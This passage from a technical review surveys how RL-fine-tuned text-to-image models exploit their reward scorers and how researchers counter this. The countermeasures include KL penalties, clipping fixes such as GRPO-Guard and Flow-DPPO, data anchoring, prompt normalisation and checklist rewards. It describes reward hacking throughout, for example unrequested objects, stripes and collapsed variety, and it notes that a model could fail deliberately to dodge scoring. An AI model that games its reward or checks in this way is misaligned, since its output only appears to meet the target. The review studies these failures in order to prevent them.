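where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Multiplied by 100, the annotators' kappa was 65.6. If people accepted half the pictures, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and a kappa of 65.6 would correspond to about 83%. They would then disagree on roughly one picture in six.

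The detector-based checker scored 72.0 and the best vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 74.3. These scores don't show that the programs judge pictures better than people do, because Elfatairy and colleagues compared each annotator with the other two but the programs with the majority of all three, which is a less noisy standard. On a second measure, which compares rankings of pictures by the share of requirements they meet, the annotators agreed with one another more (71.1) than the checker (65.1) or Qwen3-VL-32B (63.3) agreed with them.

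Small studies can also fail to detect real differences. Mun and colleagues raised their generator's GenEval 2 score from 34.2 to 71.5 by checking and correcting its pictures. On DrawBench, a set of 200 more varied prompts, VQAScore rose from 0.856 to 0.896, while ImageReward fell from 1.206 to 1.038. In a blinded study on DrawBench, people compared the system with the plain generator and three other methods, and showed no significant preference in either picture quality or how well the pictures matched the prompts.

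This result suggests that a large benchmark gain may not produce an improvement people notice on other prompts. But each comparison used 200 pairs with three ratings per pair. Even if all 600 ratings were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, and ratings of the same pair are not independent. The study makes a large benefit on DrawBench unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one.

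### How the question changes the answer

The meaning of a human score depends on the question researchers ask. Kamath and colleagues asked annotators first whether the image matched the prompt and then whether its objects were well formed. They needed only the first answer, but added the second question so that annotators wouldn't mark down a correct picture for being ugly. A single question about whether the picture was "good" would have mixed prompt match with image quality.

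The measured effects of question wording come mainly from tests of automatic judges. For the prompt "a non-wooden bench", Elfatairy and colleagues asked people whether the bench was wooden, so that the correct answer was "no". They asked vision-language models both this question and "is the bench non-wooden?". All eight models agreed less with people when the question contained the negation, by 1.3 to 18.8 points of kappa. Qwen3-VL-32B's kappa fell further, from 74.3 to 48.2, when it was asked about the whole prompt at once.

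*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) presents a benchmark of 801 very difficult prompts, including one for 23 dice that add up to 131. Hu, Bell and Zheng consider a direct question such as "are there eight blue caps?" too unreliable, so their program draws a box around each cap, asks a vision-language model whether every box is correct, and counts the boxes with ordinary code. For easy questions about what a picture contains, they found that asking once was enough. The answers agreed with people's 94.7% of the time, and taking a majority of three answers raised this only to 95.3%.

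If the program can't place reliable boxes or lines after several attempts, it leaves the picture out of the score. This avoids doubtful scores, but placement may fail because the generator drew unreadable text or the wrong objects. A generator could therefore raise its average by producing failures that the program can't score, which would be a serious weakness if anyone used the score as a reward.

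### Arena votes

Arena sites turn people's votes between pairs of pictures into ratings, often on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, the expected share of votes for a model that is rated $D$ points higher than its opponent is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

The 69-point lead that Ban and colleagues reported would mean winning about 60% of the votes. Arena ratings are a valuable check on automatic scores because people cast the votes and the developer doesn't control the voters or the scoring.

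An arena vote reflects both how attractive a picture is and how well it matches the prompt. A gain in appeal can outweigh a loss in prompt match, as in the preference models that Su and colleagues analysed, so a model's arena rating can improve while the model gets worse at following prompts.

A model can follow instructions well and still make less pleasing pictures. In GenOlympiad, GPT-6 Astra drew pictures by writing computer code and met every requirement on 40.5% of the tasks it was marked on, compared with 23.9% for the best ordinary image generator, Nano Banana Pro. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra's pictures were less pleasing, but that rating came from an automatic judge. Users voting in an arena might rank Nano Banana Pro higher, depending on what they value. Hu and colleagues also object that arena votes are expensive and don't show what a model did wrong.

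### Whether human judgement is the target

For attractiveness, human judgement is very nearly the target itself, and automatic scores are proxies for it. A picture is attractive, more or less, if the people who will use it look at it carefully and like it. But quick votes from strangers only estimate what those users would think. The LAION predictor learned from real human ratings, but those ratings reflected the taste of a fairly narrow group.

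Human ratings are a weaker standard for prompt-image alignment, because raters can be wrong. If a picture contains 22 dice and a rater counts 23, the rating is mistaken. GenOlympiad also has a prompt that asks for the structure of a molecule specified in chemical notation, which most people couldn't check. In such cases, a careful count or a chemist's inspection measures alignment better than an ordinary vote. Prompts can also be ambiguous, and then the correct rating depends on what the user meant, which a rater can only infer.

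People can share errors with a scorer too. Preference models learn from human choices, so if people tend to choose saturated pictures at a glance, a preference model will learn to reward saturation. People who judge the trained generator's images just as quickly may then approve of them. In the earlier formula, this quick preference for saturation would be part of the shared error $s$. Asking more people the same question wouldn't remove it, but giving them more time or asking separately about colour and realism might.

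Ratings of single pictures also can't reveal diversity collapse, in which a model's pictures become too alike. To detect it, researchers have to show people sets of pictures or measure variety separately.

Human ratings are also a proxy, but usually a better one for judging a finished model. The model has not trained against those raters, and people notice many things that a detector or text reader was not built to measure. In the text-rendering study by Wang, Chen and colleagues, people saw almost no difference in the lettering but did see a decline in quality, which showed up because they rated the two separately.

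## Limiting how far training moves the model

Models that exploit their rewards tend to produce images very unlike those of their base models. For example, the backgrounds may disappear, every animal may become an oil painting, or a banner may replace a map. Developers can therefore try to prevent exploitation by limiting how far training moves the model, even if they don't know what is wrong with the scorer. However, these limits can also block real improvements, because a model that almost never puts a cup to the left of an umbrella has to change to do so reliably.

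Ying Fan, Olivia Watkins and colleagues tried this approach in *DPOK* (2023), at about the same time as DDPO. Like DDPO, DPOK trains a diffusion model with a policy gradient. It uses ImageReward as the reward and adds a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's output distribution moves away from the base model's.

### The penalty for one denoising step

The KL divergence between two models' finished pictures is as hard to compute as the probability of a picture. A training program can avoid the problem by comparing the models one denoising step at a time. It gives both of them the same noisy image and prompt, and each returns a Gaussian distribution for the next, slightly cleaner image. The two Gaussians have different means, $\mu_\theta$ for the policy and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the base model, but the same spread $s$, which comes from the sampler. The KL divergence is then

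$$D_t=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

If the policy's mean for one number in the image is 0.52, the base model's is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.1, that number contributes 0.02 to the divergence at that step. Summing these contributions over all numbers and steps, and averaging over the chains that the policy produces, gives the divergence between whole chains. This is never smaller than the divergence between the finished pictures, so a small total guarantees that the policy's pictures follow a similar distribution to the base model's.

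For flow models, Liu and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of the predicted velocities. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, where $a$ sets the noise level, it simplifies to

$$D_t=\frac{1-t}{t}\left(\frac{a}{2}+\frac{1}{a}\right)^2\frac{\Delta t}{2}\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The penalty is thus a weighted squared difference between the two networks' predictions, and the weights vary a lot. The factor $(1-t)/t$ is 1/9 at $t=0.9$, near the start of sampling, and 9 at $t=0.1$, near the end. The same difference in velocity therefore costs 81 times as much late in the chain as early, because the sampler adds less noise there. As a result, the penalty leaves more freedom in the early steps, which settle a picture's layout, than in the late ones, which settle its detail.

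Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)-\beta\sum_t D_t\Big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

If the penalty were applied to finished pictures and training were perfect, the final model would follow the earlier formula for reward-weighted regression, multiplying the base model's probability for each picture by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Two pictures with the same reward would keep the relative frequency they had in the base model. For example, a detector gives full marks to four giraffes on a savanna and to four giraffes on a blank background. If the base model draws savannas ten times as often, the ideal penalised model will too. Without a penalty, training could remove the savanna without lowering the reward.

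The penalty is less effective against a scorer's mistakes. If the scorer gives higher scores to images with blank backgrounds, the ideal model produces them more often than the base model did, and $\beta$ only determines how much more often. A KL penalty should therefore work better against rewards that omit something than against rewards that score something wrongly.

### Stopping early instead

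Black and colleagues trained DDPO without a penalty. For each method they compared, they looked through the saved checkpoints and took their example pictures from the last one before the model began to deteriorate. This adds no computation to training, but somebody has to notice the deterioration, and one checkpoint has to serve every prompt even though images for different prompts can deteriorate at different times. In their ImageReward run, images for the wolves prompt deteriorated before those for the other three.

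The same run was compared with DPOK. Black and colleagues used DPOK's four prompts, reward and base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. After 20,000 reward queries, DDPO scored higher than DPOK's published results on both ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor, the second of which neither method had trained on. This suggests that a short run can do without a KL penalty. But the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because DDPO trained one model on all four prompts, DPOK trained a separate model for each, and the two used different settings. It also gives little evidence about longer runs, where a penalty should matter more.

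Black and colleagues had a reason to doubt that a KL penalty would add anything. They cite experiments with language models by Gao and colleagues, which suggested that the penalty may be equivalent in practice to early stopping. If so, a penalised run deteriorates in the same way as an unpenalised one, only more slowly, and a developer could save time by leaving the penalty out and stopping sooner.

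### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues disagree. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty, then used automatic scorers to rate pictures generated for DrawBench, a set of varied prompts unrelated to the training tasks. The training scores in the table come from each task's own test prompts. The untrained model scores 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on text and 21.72 on PickScore.

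| Reward | KL penalty | Training score | DeQA (image quality) | LAION aesthetic | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
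| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

Both models reach 0.95 on GenEval. Without the penalty, DeQA falls by 1.30, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward also fall. With it, DeQA falls by only 0.06, and the other two rise above the untrained model's scores. The text runs show the same pattern with smaller changes. A model can therefore score high on these tasks without losing quality, at least as these scorers measure it.

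With PickScore as the reward, quality does not degrade without a penalty. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because PickScore measures much the same things as the scorers used to check quality. But the unpenalised model's pictures converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this and reduced the gain in PickScore by about 6%. The scores in the table rate pictures individually, so the only evidence for the loss of variety is example pictures.

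Equal scores at the end of training don't quite refute the view that a penalty is equivalent to early stopping. The unpenalised GenEval run might have reached 0.95 with its quality intact and deteriorated afterwards, in which case stopping it at the right moment would have worked just as well. Ruling this out requires comparing quality at the same reward throughout both runs. Liu and colleagues conclude from the learning curves that a suitable penalty reaches the same high reward while maintaining quality, and that it is not equivalent to early stopping.

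A plausible explanation for this is that a penalty can change the path training takes, while early stopping only chooses a point on the path of an unpenalised run. They tuned $\beta$ so that the divergence from the base model stayed small and nearly constant during training. Under such a penalty, the model can keep learning at a roughly fixed distance from the base model, replacing changes that don't increase the reward with changes that do.

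The two sides may also be describing different failures. Gao and colleagues optimised against a learned reward model that made errors. The GenEval and text rewards fail mainly by omission, as does PickScore when it doesn't reward variety. A penalty should help most with omissions, according to the argument about the giraffes. The results show that a tuned penalty can preserve automatic quality scores on these tasks, but not that it would do so against a scorer that scores bad pictures above good ones. The comparison didn't include human ratings.

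Liu and colleagues report that the penalty slows early training and that penalised runs take longer to reach the same reward. Each penalised step also needs a prediction from the base model. Even with the penalty, they saw occasional exploitation on certain prompts.

### Why clipping fails in flow models

Flow-GRPO also inherits clipping from PPO. Clipping restrains how far the policy moves on one batch of images, relative to the slightly older network that generated them. Unlike the KL penalty, it does not compare the policy with the base model, so many small updates can still take the policy a long way from the base model.

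Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that this limit hardly works for flow models. As in DDPO, a step should stop contributing once the probability ratio $\rho_t$ passes an upper limit for a picture that scored well, or a lower limit for one that scored badly. Write $\Delta\mu=\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_\theta$ for the change in the mean and $\epsilon$ for the noise that the sampler drew. Then

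$$\log\rho_t=-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s^2}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{s}.$$

The last term averages zero, but the one before it is always negative, so the log-ratios centre on a value below zero.

Suppose an image consists of 10,000 numbers, the program averages the log-ratio over them, and an update has moved each mean by 2% of the step's spread. The log-ratio then averages $-0.0002$, with random variation of about 0.0002. If the limits are $1\pm0.0001$, about 69% of ratios fall below the lower limit and only 7% exceed the upper one. Clipping would therefore block most of the updates that push the model away from low-scoring pictures, but allow nearly all of those that pull it towards high-scoring ones, including pictures that exploit the reward.

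The imbalance was more extreme in real runs. With Flow-GRPO, Wang and colleagues recorded no ratios above the upper limit at any denoising step. Many ratios fell below the lower limit, but only at the last trained step. Updates also grew as the noise decreased, varying about twentyfold in size between steps, so training concentrated on a small part of the chain.

GRPO-Guard replaces the log-ratio with

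$$\log\hat\rho_t=s\left(\log\rho_t+\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s^2}\right)=-\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon.$$

The added term cancels the downward shift, and multiplying by $s$ makes the spread of the ratios more similar across steps. A further weight of $1/\Delta t$ reduces the variation in update size from about twentyfold to 2.5-fold. GRPO-Guard doesn't use a KL penalty.

### Stripes, giant lettering and identical faces

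Wang and colleagues found several defects in pictures from models trained without this limit. Training with DanceGRPO, a close relative of Flow-GRPO that uses a constant noise level, produced pictures with distinct horizontal and vertical stripes. When the reward was for text, lettering took up more and more of the picture during training, until little remained of the scene the prompt described. With PickScore as the reward, the Flow-GRPO model produced nearly identical faces from different random seeds and gave people distorted bodies, although the quality scores had not dropped.

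They also looked at the model's prediction of the finished picture at each stage of denoising and found damage at more than one. In the noisiest steps, the reward-exploiting model already predicted a very simple layout, such as a dog and a table with nothing around them. In the last steps, it failed to refine the detail and left noise behind.

The table compares the usual clipping with GRPO-Guard after the same number of training steps. The quality index is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each divided by the untrained model's score, so the untrained model has an index of 1.

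| Model and algorithm | Reward | Training score: usual | GRPO-Guard | Quality index: usual | GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

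In every row, quality is higher under GRPO-Guard at nearly the same training score. Because the runs were also equally long, the way a model reaches a reward evidently affects quality, which slightly weakens the early-stopping view.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the GenEval reward, however, GRPO-Guard recovered less than a third of the lost quality. Its model scored 0.87 on ImageReward, compared with 1.06 before training, while the model Flow-GRPO trained with a KL penalty scored higher than it had before training. The two studies used different prompts for these ratings, but this rough comparison suggests that repaired clipping doesn't replace a KL penalty on this task.

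GRPO-Guard is one of the few methods here that people have evaluated. They compared 100 pairs of images from models trained on the GenEval and text rewards, judging image quality, how well the images matched the prompt, and overall quality. Wang and colleagues report a clear advantage for GRPO-Guard in image quality and overall quality, but claim none in matching the prompt. They acknowledge that the method can't remove exploitation caused by the reward model's limitations.

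### Flow-DPPO's direct measurement

Ping and colleagues argue that GRPO-Guard should have replaced the ratio instead of correcting it. The ratio depends on the noise the sampler drew, so one step may be clipped and another not, even if the network has changed by the same amount at both. If $D$ is the KL divergence between the old and new networks at a step, the log-ratio has a mean of $-D$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. With $D=0.5$, the mean is $-0.5$ and the standard deviation is 1, so a single ratio is a poor measure of how far the network has moved.

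In a flow model, $D$ can be calculated directly as the squared distance between the old and new means divided by $2s^2$, since training already computes both means. Flow-DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization) blocks an update when $D$ exceeds a threshold and the update would apparently move the network further from the old one. It allows updates that bring the network back, however far it has drifted. When the researchers removed this asymmetry, training collapsed. A loose threshold made training less stable, and a tight one slowed it at first but gave slightly better final scores.

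Ping and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much an update improves the expected reward, and this bound becomes more favourable as the change at each step gets smaller. The reward in this proof is the score used in training, so the bound supports steady progress on the proxy but does not show whether the target also improves.

The earlier methods were rerun with GenEval 2 as the only reward. The PickScore and HPSv2 values in the table were measured on unrelated prompts and were not used in training.

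| Method | FLUX.2-klein-base-9B: GenEval 2 | PickScore | HPSv2 | SD 3.5 Medium: GenEval 2 | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0.210 |
| Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 | 56.6 | 19.33 | 0.206 |
| GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 | 85.8 | 19.94 | 0.214 |
| Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.285 | 78.9 | 20.45 | 0.253 |

Flow-DPPO has the best held-out scores on both models. GRPO-Guard does better than Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion, but on FLUX.2 it ends well below the untrained model. This is a poor result for a method meant to prevent exploitation, though the rerun's settings may have put it at a disadvantage. Ping and colleagues used a clipping limit of $4\times10^{-6}$ and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, which allow the model to move further than the settings Wang and colleagues used in their own GenEval runs. Those runs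 had a limit half as wide and learning rates of $1\times10^{-4}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$.

The reruns also give some support to limiting how far training moves the model. Ping and colleagues measured the final KL divergence from the base model for five methods on FLUX.2, including two with a different noise schedule. The two models that stayed nearest to the base model had the highest held-out PickScores, and the one that moved furthest, trained with GRPO-Guard, had by far the lowest. This correlation is weak evidence because it covers only five runs, and divergences under different schedules are not strictly comparable.

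Flow-DPPO's threshold, like clipping, applies to each batch, but its objective can also include a KL penalty towards the base model. Ping and colleagues tested three values of $\beta$, the penalty's strength, while training FLUX.2-klein-base-9B on several rewards together. A moderate value of $10^{-3}$ held back an early surge in PickScore and HPSv2 that they interpret as exploitation. The final GenEval 2 score was higher than without a penalty and no individual reward ended lower, so a KL penalty doesn't always reduce the final reward. They attribute this result to the penalty keeping easily raised scores from dominating the updates. But all the scores in this test were also training rewards, so it doesn't show that the pictures improved. The evidence for Flow-DPPO as a whole consists of automatic scores and example pictures, with no human ratings.

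### Resetting neurons in TDPO

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) presents temporal diffusion policy optimization (TDPO), which trains a critic, a second network that estimates the reward from a partly denoised picture. Each denoising step can then have its own reward instead of sharing the final one. TDPO doesn't directly limit how far training moves the model.

Like other networks in reinforcement learning, the critic can suffer from primacy bias, fitting the earliest samples too closely and later adapting poorly. Researchers usually blame dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input. In TDPO's critic, however, the dormant neurons seemed to protect against overoptimisation, while the active ones showed the primacy bias. A version called TDPO-R therefore resets active neurons at intervals during training, so the critic has to relearn part of its estimate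 from recent pictures. This reduces the critic's dependence on early samples but does not limit how far the reward can move the generator from its base model.

The researchers test the method mainly by training on one scorer and checking the pictures with others. Tests of this kind can miss flaws that none of the scorers detect, and they use scorers rather than human raters.

### GARDO's selective penalty and moving reference

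A KL penalty towards a weak base model also holds back real improvements. To reduce this problem, *GARDO* (2025) applies the penalty only to pictures whose rewards seem highly uncertain, so pictures with trustworthy high scores can move the model away from the base model without a penalty. It also periodically replaces the reference model with a more recent version of the policy.

Both changes weaken the guarantee that an ordinary penalty gives. The selective penalty depends on recognising which rewards are unreliable, so it will not apply when a wrong reward appears reliable. With a moving reference, the total distance the model can move has no fixed limit. If the program replaces the reference ten times, small drifts in the same direction can add up to a large one. Together, the changes limit only how quickly the model moves away from its recent versions, and only for pictures whose rewards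 seem unreliable.

GARDO also gives larger rewards to good pictures that differ from the others, which addresses diversity collapse more directly than the penalty does. The evidence for GARDO comes mainly from held-out scorers and diversity measures. These indicate less exploitation without the usual loss of training speed, but they don't show how people would judge the pictures.

### DDRL's anchor in data

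The penalties described so far measure how far the trained model diverges from the base model on images that the trained model generates. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025), or DDRL, attributes much of the remaining exploitation to this choice. Once the trained model generates images unlike the base model's training data, the base model's predictions for them may be a poor guide to what a normal image would look like, which can make the penalty unreliable.

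DDRL reverses the direction of the KL divergence. It measures how well the policy accounts for a fixed set of data, and that turns out to require nothing exotic, since the ordinary denoising loss approximates it. In outline, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)]-\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{denoise}}(\text{data}).$$

The generator thus earns reward on its own pictures while continuing its original training on the data.

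The direction of the divergence makes a large difference to variety. Suppose photographs make up half the pictures in the data and half of those from the base model, and the rest are paintings. If reinforcement learning reduces photographs to 1% of the output, the usual divergence is about 0.64 and the reversed one about 1.61. At one photograph in 10,000, the usual divergence is only 0.69, close to its maximum, while the reversed one has reached 3.9 and keeps rising without limit as photographs become rarer. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the usual penalty for abandoning photographs, but the reversed penalty increasingly discourages the model from dropping anything the data contain. This can also make the model inherit the data's faults, so the safeguard depends partly on the choice of data.

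DDRL has by far the largest human evaluation of the methods in this section, with about ten thousand double-blind ratings. People preferred its results to those of the competing methods, and the rewards also rose. This is strong evidence that anchoring to data can work with reinforcement learning, but the experiments used high-resolution video, so they are only indirect evidence about still-image models trained with rewards from a detector, a text reader or an aesthetic score.

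## Changing the reward to make it harder to exploit

A KL penalty does not correct the scorer's mistakes, so researchers have also tried to fix the reward. They have tried correcting an existing scorer, adding a second one to cover what the first leaves out, or letting the scorer change during training.

### Comparing the prompt with altered prompts

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, first showed that exploitation occurs with several scorers. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on CLIP, BLIP-2 (a later relative of BLIP), ImageReward and PickScore. In the published examples, too much training on any of the four made the pictures worse and less faithful to their prompts.

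They then measured how well each scorer agreed with people. Three annotators judged whether each of 27,500 pictures matched its prompt, and the researchers calculated how often a scorer ranked an accepted picture above a rejected one for the same prompt. Guessing would give 50%. On counting prompts such as "three deer", CLIP ranked the accepted picture higher 60% of the time, and PickScore, the best of the four, did so 73% of the time.

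Their correction, TextNorm, scores the picture against the real prompt $c$ and against several altered prompts $c_1,\dots,c_m$, and returns

$$\tilde r(x,c)=\frac{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{r(x,c_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the result responds to differences. For "a photo of two dogs", the altered prompts might ask for three dogs or three cats. A simple rule can write them for short prompts, and a language model does it for longer ones.

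Suppose a scorer gives two pictures the same 0.80 for "two dogs". The first picture scores 0.60 for "three dogs" and 0.30 for "three cats". The second, which shows three dogs, scores 0.90 and 0.30. With $\tau=0.1$, the normalised scores for "two dogs" are 0.88 and 0.27, so comparing prompts separates two pictures that had the same raw score.

If richer colour raised all three scores of a picture by 0.1, its normalised score wouldn't change. In Su and colleagues' terms for preference models, the picture's general appeal $a(x)$ cancels, and only its match with the prompt remains. A generator can therefore no longer make up for drawing the wrong number of dogs by making the picture prettier.

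TextNorm raised agreement with people on counting prompts from 73% to 81%. However, the version Kim and colleagues tested also combines PickScore with ImageReward, which accounts for most of the gain. Over all the prompts, PickScore alone reached 76.4% agreement, adding altered prompts raised it to 78.0%, and adding ImageReward raised it to 82.2%. Using random prompts instead of carefully altered ones lowered agreement to 64.1%, probably because unrelated prompts score so low that nearly every picture gets a normalised score close to 1. The researchers also tuned the settings lightly on this benchmark, which may have inflated the results.

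In the training test, people compared pictures from models trained on TextNorm with pictures from the untrained model and from models trained on ImageReward or PickScore. After reward-weighted regression, people preferred the TextNorm pictures on prompt match about twice as often as the alternatives, and image quality was similar. After DDPO, TextNorm's lead on prompt match was larger, but its pictures looked worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because their annotators had mainly judged prompt match. A more direct cause may be that visual appeal cancels out of the TextNorm formula, so the reward does nothing to preserve it. The study covered only 30 prompts, all from the benchmark used for tuning.

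### Flattening narrow peaks

A scorer may also have narrow peaks, where a tiny change to the pixels raises the score a lot without making the picture visibly better. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, compare such peaks to adversarial attacks on classifiers. Their remedy replaces a picture's score with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood around it:

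$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right).$$

The approximation takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For example, a picture on a narrow peak might score 0.90 but have a neighbour at 0.60, while a picture on a broad hill scores 0.80 and has no neighbour below 0.78. The flattened reward ranks the second picture higher, even though its original score is lower. Kim and Sim also shift the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward before calculating each update.

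To check that sharpness matters, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and recorded how much the score dropped within the neighbourhood. The size of the drop correlated negatively with PickScore ($-0.80$) and ImageReward ($-0.67$). But these measurements come from successive points in training, so sharpness and exploitation could both grow as training continues without one causing the other.

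The table shows results for two training methods on a set of benchmark prompts. HPSv2.1 is the training score, and the other two scores are held out.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

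With AlignProp, PickScore fell without flattening but rose with it. Ordinary AlignProp barely improved its own training score, though, so flattening seems to have improved the optimisation as well as making the reward harder to exploit. ReFL did well without flattening and gained only a little from it. In a study on two newer generators, 17 annotators preferred the flattened version's pictures in 57% to 65% of comparisons for appearance and 57% to 68% for prompt match. Kim and Sim call this study too small for firm conclusions.

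They tested the idea only on methods that pass the scorer's gradient into the generator, and left policy-gradient methods such as DDPO to later work. Flattening the reward also can't help with a broad preference. If an aesthetic predictor scores every oil painting above every photograph, there is no narrow peak to flatten, because paintings similar to a high-scoring one also score highly.

### A judge tuned on 200 pictures

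Hong and colleagues found that common rewards fail to detect malformed objects, so they built ArtifactReward to score that fault alone. The score is computed by asking a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and taking the probability that it answers "no". They tuned the question and left the model's weights unchanged.

The tuning needs about 200 generated pictures that people have labelled clean or flawed. A program tests the current instruction on them and collects the mistakes. A language model then suggests what went wrong and rewrites the instruction. The program keeps the versions that predict the labels best and repeats the cycle. The first instruction was a single short question. An optimised version lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the judge to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

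The tuned judge reached 80% accuracy on the 202 test pairs, scoring the flawed picture higher in 39 of them. Hong and colleagues added this judge, ArtifactReward, to several existing rewards for Janus-Pro and tested the results on WISE, where GPT-4o rates the pictures. Each cell shows the rating without ArtifactReward and then with it.

| Other rewards | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
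|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| Alignment judge | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |

Realism rose in every case, and consistency with the prompt rose in all but one, where it stayed about the same. Aesthetic ratings fell clearly whenever the rewards included HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less saturated colour. If they are right, the drop is a reasonable trade-off for removing exaggerated colour. Both models trained on HPS and ArtifactReward were still rated higher for aesthetics than the untrained Janus-Pro.

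The realism gains are hard to interpret because GPT-4o had also rated the small model as more realistic after the training that produced the malformed objects. The sample pictures show fewer malformed objects, but no people rated the results.

### The Arena study: five million votes and a checklist

Ban and colleagues combined several of these ideas in the most complete attempt so far. They trained a Bradley–Terry preference model, built on the large vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B, on about 5 million votes from the Arena site. The votes were cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. During training, they slightly altered the pictures' colours and added faint noise so that small differences in colour and noise would affect the score less.

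Even this model failed as the only reward. Ban and colleagues used it to train FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT. At each saved checkpoint, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model, compared the trained generator's pictures with the base model's on 1,000 prompts. The best checkpoint won only 51% of comparisons, and with PickScore as the reward the best won 46%, although both rewards kept rising. On faithfulness to the prompt, both runs had win rates below 50% from the start and got worse. The run on the Arena votes stayed about even with the base model on aesthetics, so it was giving up requested content to keep its pictures attractive.

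These judgements are automated, and a second automated judge, GPT-5.4, ranked the two runs in the opposite order, giving the same checkpoints 42% and 52%. Neither set of scores shows a clear improvement over the base model.

To keep what the prompt asked for in the picture, Ban and colleagues added a checklist to the reward. A language model broke 10,000 prompts into about 182,000 yes/no questions, and Qwen3.6-27B answered them for each picture. As in the Davidsonian Scene Graph, a question about an object's colour fails automatically if the object is missing. The checklist reward is the share of "yes" answers. When trained on this reward alone, the image model won only 37% of comparisons, because its pictures lost detail, style and scenery. When trained on the checklist and the preference model together, it won 59%.

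The combination led to a new exploit. One prompt described children's toys that appeared only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained model drew the shapes but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. An extra object can make it easier for the judge to answer "yes" when asked about toys, and none of the questions were about whether the object belonged there.

A second checklist therefore covers things that should be absent. For a colouring-book page, it requires a plain white background and no unrequested objects. When Ban and colleagues applied this list to every prompt, the image model also removed harmless background detail, in one example leaving a flat white field much like those from the small-file reward. To prevent this, they had a language model label each prompt strict, neutral or open, and they counted the second checklist only for strict prompts, about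 3,100 of the 10,000. "Cat in red moccasins" is open, so the image model is free to add other things around the cat. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the language model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

### The veto

Ban and colleagues next examined 205 cases in which their best model so far had failed, and found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested garbled text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin. It also produced photorealistic images when prompts asked for other styles, such as a storybook illustration in the manner of the Swedish illustrator Elsa Beskow.

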